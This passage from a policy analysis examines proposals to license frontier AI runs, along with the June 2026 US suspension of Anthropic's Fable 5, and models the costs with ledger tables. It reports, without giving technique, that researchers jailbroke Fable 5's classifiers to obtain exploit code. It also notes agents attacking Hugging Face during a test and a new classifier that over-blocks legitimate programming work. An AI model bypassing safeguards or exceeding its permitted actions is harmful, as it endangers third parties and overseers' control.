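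Government testing also needs money. The June 2026 draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would have given the federal testing centre $300m over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Korea Times reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture plan to put a combined $2bn or more into independent AI assessment over five years. That is about $400m a year, four times the centre's annual funding under the draft, and half of it would come from Anthropic, which itself needs assessing.

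### Safe enough or worth the cost

The bills define the harm they aim to prevent quite precisely. In the June draft, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1bn of property damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft uses the same two numbers. The two thresholds are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths come to $0.5bn at Jones's figure of $10m each. In the ledger's terms, this definition sets a minimum for H. It gives no maximum for p apart from the word "foreseeable", and it leaves out V, C, S and B.

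Investors would therefore keep most of the control over which runs go ahead. A run would go ahead if they expected a profit and officials didn't find it too dangerous. A safety licence conflicts with the funding rule's claim that officials shouldn't veto runs, but not with its claim that they shouldn't subsidise them.

Suppose an authority considers only safety and approves any run with less than a 0.04% chance of causing a $10tn catastrophe. The three hypothetical runs below each cost $10bn.

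| $bn | Near-copy of a rival's model | Model with large medical benefits | Model that earns too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin (V) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Benefits to others (S) | 1 | 30 | 8 |
| Profit taken from rivals (B) | −10 | −6 | −6 |
| Expected harm (pH) | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Cost (C) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Value to society | −8 | 16 | 1 |
| Investors | Fund it | Fund it | Refuse |
| Authority | Approves | Refuses | Approves |

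The near-copy goes ahead even though it wastes $8bn, and neither of the worthwhile runs does. The same authority would stop the original hypothetical run at a 0.2% risk, which would save society $16bn, so it could still do far more good than harm. But a safety test can correct only one of the mistakes investors make.

Governments sometimes ask whether a project is needed. In many American states, a utility that wants to build a power station must first show regulators that the public needs it. The utility's customers usually can't switch to another supplier, and they pay for the plant through their bills even if it was a mistake. Frontier developers' customers can switch, and if a model sells badly, the loss falls on the investors who estimated V and C. An official therefore has much less reason to check V against C.

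S and B are harder to leave out, because investors have no reason to count them. Drug regulation offers a partial precedent. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, though it doesn't consider the price. It approves cancer drugs with terrible side effects, for example, because the disease is worse. It can make that comparison because a company applies to treat a particular illness and runs trials on patients who have it. Officials would find it much harder to add up the benefits of a model that people use for everything from homework to chip design. A licensing authority could still allow a somewhat higher risk for a model with a specific, tested benefit, and the medical model in the table shows how much that could matter.

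### Who decides, and who has to prove the case

Under Belfield's scheme, a developer can't start training until it convinces the regulator that the run is acceptably safe. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer train and release a model without the government's permission, but the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. The power to restrict internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when they were not serving customers.

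A developer that disagreed with the order could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify it. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before a model could be halted. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask the same district court to halt the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the order would come before the hearing. A few days' delay would matter little if risk were building slowly, but could be disastrous if a model were already attacking power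 grids. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The burden of proof could decide most cases, because nobody can measure p precisely. Whether the developer has to prove its run safe or the secretary has to prove it dangerous, the side with the burden will often lose.

The wording of the FRONTIER Act makes this harder to predict. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, a model with a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster already presents such a risk, so the secretary could stop it. A judge who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would probably want evidence that the disaster was close, and on that reading the hypothetical run would go ahead. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have milder powers to make companies fix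 gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also prevent the rest of the federal government from stopping a model over such a risk. That would limit improvised interventions like the one in June 2026, when the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

### How long it takes and how permission ends

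A bill to create an AI Safety Board would give the board access to a model for 45 days. If the developer of the hypothetical run had to delay release by 45 days while rivals kept working, V would fall from $12bn to $10.5bn and investors would still fund the run.

According to PolicyRisk, another unofficial summary, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could begin with a provisional stage of about 45 days, followed by a final order of up to 90 days that the secretary could renew. Together, the two stages would take about four and a half months and cost the developer $4.5bn. Temporary orders like this discourage investment much less than permanent refusals do. Investors would still expect to profit if they thought the chance of a temporary order was below about 44%, whereas a one in six chance of a permanent refusal is enough to make the run only break even.

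The fines would not always make a developer obey. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10m per violation per day, or $300m a month for a single violation, but the hypothetical developer gains more than three times that from a month at the frontier. The threat of prison is probably more persuasive. PolicyRisk says people who wilfully defied an order could face up to ten years.

Withdrawing permission is effective only while the developer runs the model on its own or rented computers. Once the developer has published the weights, or somebody has stolen them, an order to the developer doesn't stop other people from running copies. Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A developer probably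 couldn't meet that requirement for an open-weight model.

### The proposals in December 2026

| Proposal | What it controls | Who decides | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release | Energy Department runs the tests | The developer must take part | Introduced in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release and internal use | Commerce secretary, then the courts | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
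| Senate draft | Release | Government, with a challenge in federal court | Whether the model is unsafe; details undecided | No text published when Reuters reported the terms in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1bn in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Private draft |
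| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development and release | A new federal agency | Dangerous capabilities | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Licence for public offerings | Sales of shares to the public | A federal licensing authority | Independent evaluation, power to pause, insurance | Proposed in an October 2026 essay |

The Senate draft would also create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Developers would not need to get permission first under this duty, but a court could presumably hold them to it afterwards.

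The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for the stricter bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would override state laws only where they are weaker than the federal law. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

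None of these proposals had become law by 1 December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a licensing bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override the veto. Something close to the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in its original form, therefore has a better chance than the Sanders-Casar pause. Representative Ro Khanna, who supports the pause, also plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until a list of federal safeguards is in place.

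### A licence to sell shares

In an October 2026 essay in Common Dreams, the economist Jeffrey Sachs called for a law requiring frontier developers to hold a federal licence before any public share offering. To get the licence, a developer would need independent evaluation of its models before deployment, plus insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". The authorities could pause training or deployment regardless of the developer's computing contracts. Sachs also wants Congress to consider making managers and directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, for a catastrophic failure.

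Sachs argues that it would be much harder to slow AI down once AI companies are listed on the stock market. Pension funds and index funds would own the shares, so millions of households would have a reason to oppose any pause. The opinion article in The Korea Times argues that listing would help instead, because investors want to know that a company can control its agents. It suggests copying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting and requires many companies to pay an independent auditor to check them. AI companies would have to do the same for their most important safety controls.

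Both could be right about shareholders. They should welcome an audit, because it costs little and protects the value of their shares. But they may oppose a long pause, which could cost them billions and would mostly prevent harm to other people.

Sachs cites laws that required railways and utilities to get approval before issuing securities, as electric utilities still must. Those laws mainly protected customers and investors from companies that borrowed too much, so regulators had to look at a company's finances. Sachs would use the same power for safety. The author Naomi Klein and the comedian Ilana Glazer also want to block the listings, but their reasons are closer to the laws' original purpose. They worry that AI companies may never be consistently profitable and that index funds would pass the losses on to ordinary savers, according to Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have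 a Message*.

Sachs wanted Congress to stop share offerings until it had passed a licensing law, but Anthropic has already listed and probably won't need to sell more shares for years. A condition on future offerings would affect OpenAI, which hasn't listed yet, but not its largest competitor. Sachs partly anticipated this by extending the licence to the frontier work of companies that are already public, such as Alphabet and Meta. For those companies, the requirement would be an ordinary licence to develop AI, unconnected to selling shares. His insurance condition also needs a limit, because no developer could buy cover for a $10tn catastrophe.

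### Rules in the European Union and China

The European Union doesn't require approval before training or release, but it can act against a model afterwards. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $81bn, Anthropic's rate at the end of October, the maximum fine is about $2.4bn, slightly more than investors expect to gain from the hypothetical run.

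China comes closer to licensing releases. Since 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion, and register it with the authorities, if they want to offer it to the public. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. Under official guidance, companies should check samples of the model's answers and confirm that it refuses forbidden questions. Much of this concerns political content, such as challenges to state power. Companies don't need to register models they use only internally, so the rules wouldn't cover a dangerous model before its release. Neither the European nor the Chinese authorities assess whether a training run is worth its cost.

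### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should target companies instead of models. They suggest covering companies whose total spending on AI research passes a threshold, such as $1bn a year. Computing thresholds go out of date as methods change, while a company at the frontier will probably keep spending heavily whatever methods it uses. Many risks also depend on how the company behaves, such as how well it protects its models from theft and what it lets them do internally. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls instead of approving each loan.

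Licensing companies based on their spending suits developers that change their models many times a year, because regulators wouldn't have to decide which change creates a new model. It would also leave a university or small company free to modify an existing model. The weakness is that a small company could build something dangerous cheaply without needing a licence. Big companies might also try to avoid the rule by moving research into separate firms, so the law would have to add up the spending of everyone under common control. Anthropic's draft covers only companies that both train very large models and exceed a financial threshold.

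Officials could regulate companies without a licence, using inspections, reports and fines. A licence would give them much more leverage, because a developer that lost it would lose its whole business. But officials might never dare revoke it, because thousands of companies depend on Anthropic's models, and a regulator worried about one training run would be unlikely to cut them all off. It would need smaller penalties, such as a ban on new runs while existing products stay on sale.

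Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing models or companies because they doubt that licensing can keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. As training gets cheaper, more people can do it, and a licensing authority would have to watch all of them, in every country. They also fear that if a few licensed companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect a great many products at once. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, for example by fixing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

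Their objection is much stronger against a permanent ban on a capability than against a delay. If open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, refusing to release a leading model gives everyone else those four months to prepare. Companies could use the time, and the withheld model, to find and fix flaws in important software. A delay is less useful against biological weapons, because four months is too short to develop and distribute new vaccines.

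## The American restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

The United States has no licensing law for frontier AI. Even so, in June 2026 its government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days and held back OpenAI's for about two weeks. In both cases it restricted the release of finished models but did not restrict training.

### From a voluntary framework to an export order

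On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

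A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend software, and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, then found a jailbreak, or a way round those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Gizmodo reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the jailbreak, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

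At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main instruction, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), was to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models available.

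### How a rule about foreigners removed a model for everyone

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let an Indian engineer in Ohio use Fable 5, or to let its own foreign employees use it.

Anthropic could have kept serving Americans only if it knew which users were American. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With a few weeks' notice, it could perhaps have verified some customers, as banks do. Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose.

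Reddie thinks export law is poorly suited to a model like Fable 5. The model stays on the company's servers, and customers abroad receive only its answers. Whether existing law lets the government treat such access as an export is still open to debate. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States has used export controls this way.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already questioned the procedure in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*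 (2026). They asked whether Lutnick had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. The regulation he apparently relied on concerns use by a foreign military's intelligence services, so they also asked why he thought such services might use the model.

### The standard the government applied

Lutnick didn't name a test that Fable 5 had failed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that his letter gave no details and that officials had verbally described only a narrow jailbreak. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak. It argued that recalling models for flaws this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create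 a transparent process for doing so.

Anthropic later repeated Amazon's demonstration on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. In the ledger, p counts only the risk that a model adds, and on this evidence the jailbreak added almost none. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. A narrow jailbreak can also be a sign that someone will find a broader one, which Anthropic thinks will probably happen eventually.

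Officials explained the decision in several ways. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's explanation that Anthropic didn't respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he said the job belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old safeguards, which had supposedly failed, and the new ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

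Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds the concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. That might justify cutting off the partner, but it is a weak reason to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The version with fewer safeguards became available again first, probably because officials could choose who used it.

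Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA. An official would describe a licence in similar words, although Trump's order had stated that it was not intended to create one.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, so customers sometimes get a weaker model for legitimate work.

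Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, in exchange for lifting the controls, to look for security risks and deal with them, help write standards for future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific. It promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this expanded work that had been going on for nearly two years, so not all of it resulted from the order.

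Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak would score higher if it

- gave an attacker abilities that existing tools don't,
- worked for many kinds of attack,
- took little effort to turn into a real attack, and
- was easy for other people to discover.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first of these, because cheaper models could already do the same thing. A scale like this could give officials a published threshold for acting, though the companies drafting it would have an interest in setting the threshold high.

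### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model to only Trump-approved customers* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback.

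OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, but a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI had good reason to take that seriously after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

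In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. The company also said the model was below the critical level for hacking in its safety framework. In tests on web browsers, the model had found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but hadn't produced a complete attack by itself.

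Altman made a narrower objection. He wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Officials can give every model the same test, whereas a list of customers gives the companies on it an advantage over their competitors. A bank with GPT-5.6 could find flaws in its software that a bank without it would miss. But officials who fear misuse have a reason to care who the first users are.

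The administration approved a broad release, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026). Altman was more positive by then. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) quotes him as saying that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He didn't say what OpenAI had changed during the talks, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes made the model safer.

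### A licence without known requirements

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who wants the law to regulate companies instead of models, published the best-known criticism, *What Should Be Done*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in late June. He was about to join OpenAI, which had a large stake in the outcome, though he presented the argument as his own. Ball argued that Trump's "voluntary" framework was really a compulsory licence, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew the requirements for getting one. He expected the officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard they trusted.

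Ball was too pessimistic about the refusals, since the government had approved both companies' models by 9 July. But it apparently approved them without a public standard, which supports his complaint about unknown requirements. Another developer couldn't learn from the approvals what it would have to do.

He also conceded that the government's worry was real, writing that "nothing about the fundamental security and safety concerns is illegitimate". He said the government was unprepared because officials and their allies had spent the previous year dismissing such risks, and that few of the people now making decisions had any experience with frontier AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman, by contrast, called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", though he said so on the day he got his approval.

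Unwritten requirements also make it hard to rule out favouritism. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them without restrictions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment. Senator Warner also questioned the motive, and told CyberScoop that Congress should pass a law for testing and approving models under consistent rules. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the only reason. But if the criteria had been published, Anthropic could have tried to show that it met them.

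The best defence of the government is that it acted quickly and obtained something useful. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, with a new safeguard and a promise of earlier access for government testers. A Commerce Department spokesman emphasised the speed to Semafor. A formal process with hearings might have been slower. For example, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could last four and a half months.

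The episode provides much less evidence about licensing training. Officials reacted to a jailbreak of a finished model, and Anthropic and OpenAI remained free to start new runs throughout June. At most, the order may have slowed Anthropic's research a little by barring its foreign employees from using the two models.

### What the delay cost

Ball also argued that developers recover much of the cost of a model in the first few months after its release, so each week of delay is expensive. Suppose the hypothetical run earns its $12bn margin evenly over a lead of 26 weeks, or 182 days, instead of the 12 months assumed so far. Losing 18 of those days costs

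18 ÷ 182 × $12bn = $1.2bn,

or about 10% of the margin. The cost is smaller if the lead is longer, and much smaller if rivals have to wait as well, because the developer then earns the same money later.

| Assumption | 18-day delay | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 26-week lead, rivals don't wait | $1.2bn | $2.0bn |
| 12-month lead, rivals don't wait | $0.6bn | $1.0bn |
| Every developer waits equally long | $0.1bn | $0.2bn |

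For a developer with a 26-week lead, a 30-day delay would eliminate the whole $2bn profit that investors expect from the run. Trump's framework allows a review of that length, but the review needn't delay the release if officials test the model while the developer runs its own tests. A developer can plan for such a review, but not for an order that arrives three days after the launch.

These figures probably overstate what a developer loses, because some customers will use its older models in the meantime. They also leave out losses to users. The NSA was testing Mythos when it lost access, according to Tech Brew.

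A delay that costs the developer $1.2bn is justified if it lowers the probability of a $10tn catastrophe by at least 0.012 percentage points, or about one in 8,300. Amazon's jailbreak alone hardly justifies assuming a reduction that large if much weaker models could do what the jailbroken model did. The case for the delay depends on the new commitments and on what officials learned about testing later models.

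Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what the restrictions cost either company. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, which included all 18 days, and its revenue rose 45% in the third. These results don't show that the order was harmless. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so it had no steady revenue to compare with, and Anthropic could use the idle chips to run other models because customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

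Share prices also can't show how investors reacted, because neither company was listed in June. Kahn thought the order might make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic's planned listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also saw a risk to it. Investors valued the company at $965bn in May, and in November they still bought about $107bn of its shares. The June order didn't stop Anthropic from raising money, but investors might have paid more if they had been sure that the government wouldn't switch off Anthropic's next model.

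## What licensing costs when the licensing body is wrong

The June 2026 restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but a permanent licensing body would keep making mistakes. It makes a false approval when it licenses a run that does net harm, and a false refusal when it rejects a run that would have done net good. Officials could avoid every false approval by refusing all runs, or every false refusal by approving all of them, so counting only one type of mistake is a poor way to judge their performance.

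### Why officials may refuse too much

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a libertarian commentary on drug regulation, explains why FDA officials might fear approving a dangerous drug more than rejecting one that works. Journalists can find some of the dangerous drug's victims. The people who die for lack of the rejected drug lie in an "invisible graveyard", because nobody knows which of them it would have saved.

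Suppose an official concludes from the evidence that a run has a probability r of being dangerous. A safe run is worth $4bn to society and a dangerous one costs it $16bn, so society gains on average from approval if r is below 20%. If the official feels blamed for the full $16bn loss when they approve a dangerous run, but for only a quarter of the $4bn loss when they refuse a safe one, they will approve only when r is below about 6%. They will therefore refuse runs with r between about 6% and 20%, even though society would gain on average from each of them.

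FDA officials face criticism in Congress both for approving drugs and for refusing them. FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach defends agency decisions before House subcommittee* describes a hearing on whether fraudulent trial data had influenced the approval of the antibiotic Ketek. A House member criticised the FDA for demanding another trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *Physician tells Senate*, which also covers the FDA's rejections of rare-disease treatments, reports a doctor's complaint to the Senate that dealing with the agency was like talking to a brick wall.

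Nobody knows who would have benefited from a refused AI model, so those people can't organise the way patients with a particular disease can organise around a particular drug. The refused developer has money and lawyers and would certainly complain, but about its own lost profit.

### How common dangerous runs have to be

The $4bn is the value of the hypothetical run before expected harm, and the −$16bn is its value at a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. Let q be the share of proposed runs that are dangerous in this sense. If investors fund everything, the average value per proposal, in billions of dollars, is

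4(1 − q) − 16q = 4 − 20q.

Suppose a licensing body refuses 20% of the safe runs and approves 30% of the dangerous ones (both rates are invented). Each run it approves also costs society $1bn in delay, paperwork and officials' time.

| | Safe run | Dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| Value if investors fund everything | $4bn | −$16bn |
| Chance of getting a licence | 80% | 30% |
| Value once licensed | $3bn | −$17bn |
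| Average value per proposal under licensing | $2.4bn | −$5.1bn |

Licensing therefore yields

2.4(1 − q) − 5.1q = 2.4 − 7.5q.

The two rules are equally good when q, the share of proposed runs that are dangerous, is 12.8%. Below that, society does better by funding every run. Between 12.8% and 32%, it does better with the licence. Above 32%, even the licensed runs do more harm than good on average, so the best policy is to refuse all runs.

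The $1bn cost of the procedure matters as much as the false refusals. Without it, licensing would be worthwhile once q passed 6.7%, so a faster and cheaper procedure could justify licensing even if dangerous runs were only about half as common as they now need to be.

A licensing body that can't tell safe runs from dangerous ones is never the best choice. If it refused half of each, society would do better to fund every run when q is below 20% and refuse every run when q is above 20%. A body that approves 80% of safe runs is never the best choice if it also approves more than about 56% of dangerous ones.

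Someone who thinks 5% of frontier runs are dangerous and someone who thinks 25% are will disagree about licensing even if they have the same opinion of the officials. For the reasons given earlier, nobody can settle that disagreement by measuring the actual share of dangerous runs, and better officials would narrow it only a little.

### When refused runs move abroad

This section has so far assumed that a refused training run doesn't happen. But if the developer or a foreign rival trains the same model abroad, and it has the same effects on the world, the refusal changes nothing.

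| Share of refused runs that go ahead abroad | Licensing does better once q exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
| A quarter | 14.7% |
| Half | 18.5% |
| Three-quarters | 28.6% |
| All | Never |

The threshold rises slowly at first, so a few runs moving abroad would not defeat the purpose of a licence. A less careful foreign developer would weaken the case for licensing more. If its version of a dangerous run carried a 0.4% risk of catastrophe instead of 0.2%, the run would cost the world $36bn instead of $16bn. Refusing the run at home would then make things worse if the run had more than a 44% chance of moving abroad.

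After Congress tightened the rules in 1962, American drug companies moved some of their work abroad. They increasingly launched new drugs there first, and had to build factories there because they couldn't export drugs the FDA hadn't approved. But a strict rule in a large market can restrain companies elsewhere too. Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that most new British drugs came from companies with large American sales, which had less reason to develop a drug if they couldn't afford to get it approved in the United States.

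A licence requirement for selling AI models to Americans would apply to any foreign developer that wanted American customers. It would not apply to a foreign government that wanted a model for its own army, or to a developer that mainly wanted the model to do its research. How many training runs would move abroad also depends on whether other countries have enough advanced chips and whether they have similar rules.

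### Why the average can mislead

Suppose q is 10%, a little below the threshold. Funding everything is then worth $2bn per proposal, while licensing is worth $1.65bn. Over 250 proposals, licensing costs society $87.5bn on average.

That average doesn't show the large difference in risk. Licensing cuts the number of dangerous runs that go ahead from 25 to seven or eight, and the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 4.9% to 1.5%. But even without licensing, there is about a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens, in which case society ends up some $440bn richer than it would have been with licensing. In hindsight, the licensing body would then look like a waste of money.

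The calculation is right if society can absorb a $10tn loss and carry on. If the catastrophe would also destroy the benefits of later progress, $10tn is too low an estimate of the loss. In this example, another $2.5tn of permanent loss is enough to make licensing the better rule.

Most false refusals, by contrast, can be corrected. The developer can apply again in a year with better evidence, so society loses a year of benefits instead of all of them. This argument has limits, because a patient's death during that year is also irreversible. It supports temporary refusals with a review date much more than permanent ones.

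### Certificates of need for hospitals

Most American states require hospitals and clinics to get a certificate of need before they open, expand or buy certain equipment. These laws are the closest precedent for having officials judge whether a training run is worth its cost, because they require regulators to consider whether the public needs an investment as well as whether it is safe.

New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964, and a federal act of 1975 pushed nearly all the other states to follow. At the time, insurers and the government paid hospitals whatever their treatment had cost, so hospitals had little reason to economise. Economists worried about a "medical arms race", in which hospitals competed by buying equipment they didn't need. Congress changed how the government paid hospitals in 1983 and repealed the act in 1986, but 35 states still had certificate-of-need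 laws in January 2024.

*What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews research on these laws, with a grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have a stake in the findings. Sixteen studies suggest that the laws reduce the number of competing facilities, and four find no clear effect. Operations that only hospitals perform are no safer under the laws, and sometimes less safe. After Pennsylvania repealed its law in 1996, more heart-bypass patients went to surgeons whose patients had lower death rates. For operations that small clinics also perform, most results favour the laws, perhaps because officials turned away unsafe clinics.

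Courtemanche and Garuccio found little sign of the higher prices and profits that economists would expect from less competition. Hospitals' average operating margin in 2024 was 5.1% in states that require certificates and 5.9% in the others. One explanation is that the laws stop existing hospitals from expanding as well as keeping new ones out. Another is that the government or insurers decide much of what hospitals can charge.

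The evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of studies. Many only compare states that require certificates with states that don't, and the two groups also differ in wealth, health and population. Better studies follow states that changed their laws, but few states have changed the same rule at the same time.

*Certificate of need laws* (Conover and Bailey, 2020), the most complete attempt to add up the laws' costs and benefits, draws on 90 articles. It estimates that the laws cost $3.9bn a year and bring benefits of $3.6bn, a net loss of $302m. Yet it also estimates a 54% chance that the benefits exceed the costs. Both can be true because the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. The hypothetical run is similar, with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss.

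Mitchell (2025), in *Certificate‐of‐Need laws in healthcare*, reviewed more than 450 tests in 128 papers and called the evidence that the laws fail "overwhelming". Courtemanche and Garuccio reply that in an earlier count by Mitchell, repeal improved outcomes in 51% of tests. That suggests repealing the laws would achieve less than their critics hope, though it hardly supports the laws themselves.

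The most useful warning for AI is about letting competitors argue against an application, which nearly all these states do. In Kentucky, officials rejected 16% of the applications that nobody opposed and 57% of those that somebody did. Decisions took an average of 5.4 months without opposition and 10.2 months with it. In West Virginia, officials rejected only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because of competitors' opposition. Competitors may pick the weakest applications to fight, so we can't attribute the whole difference between opposed and unopposed applications to their objections.

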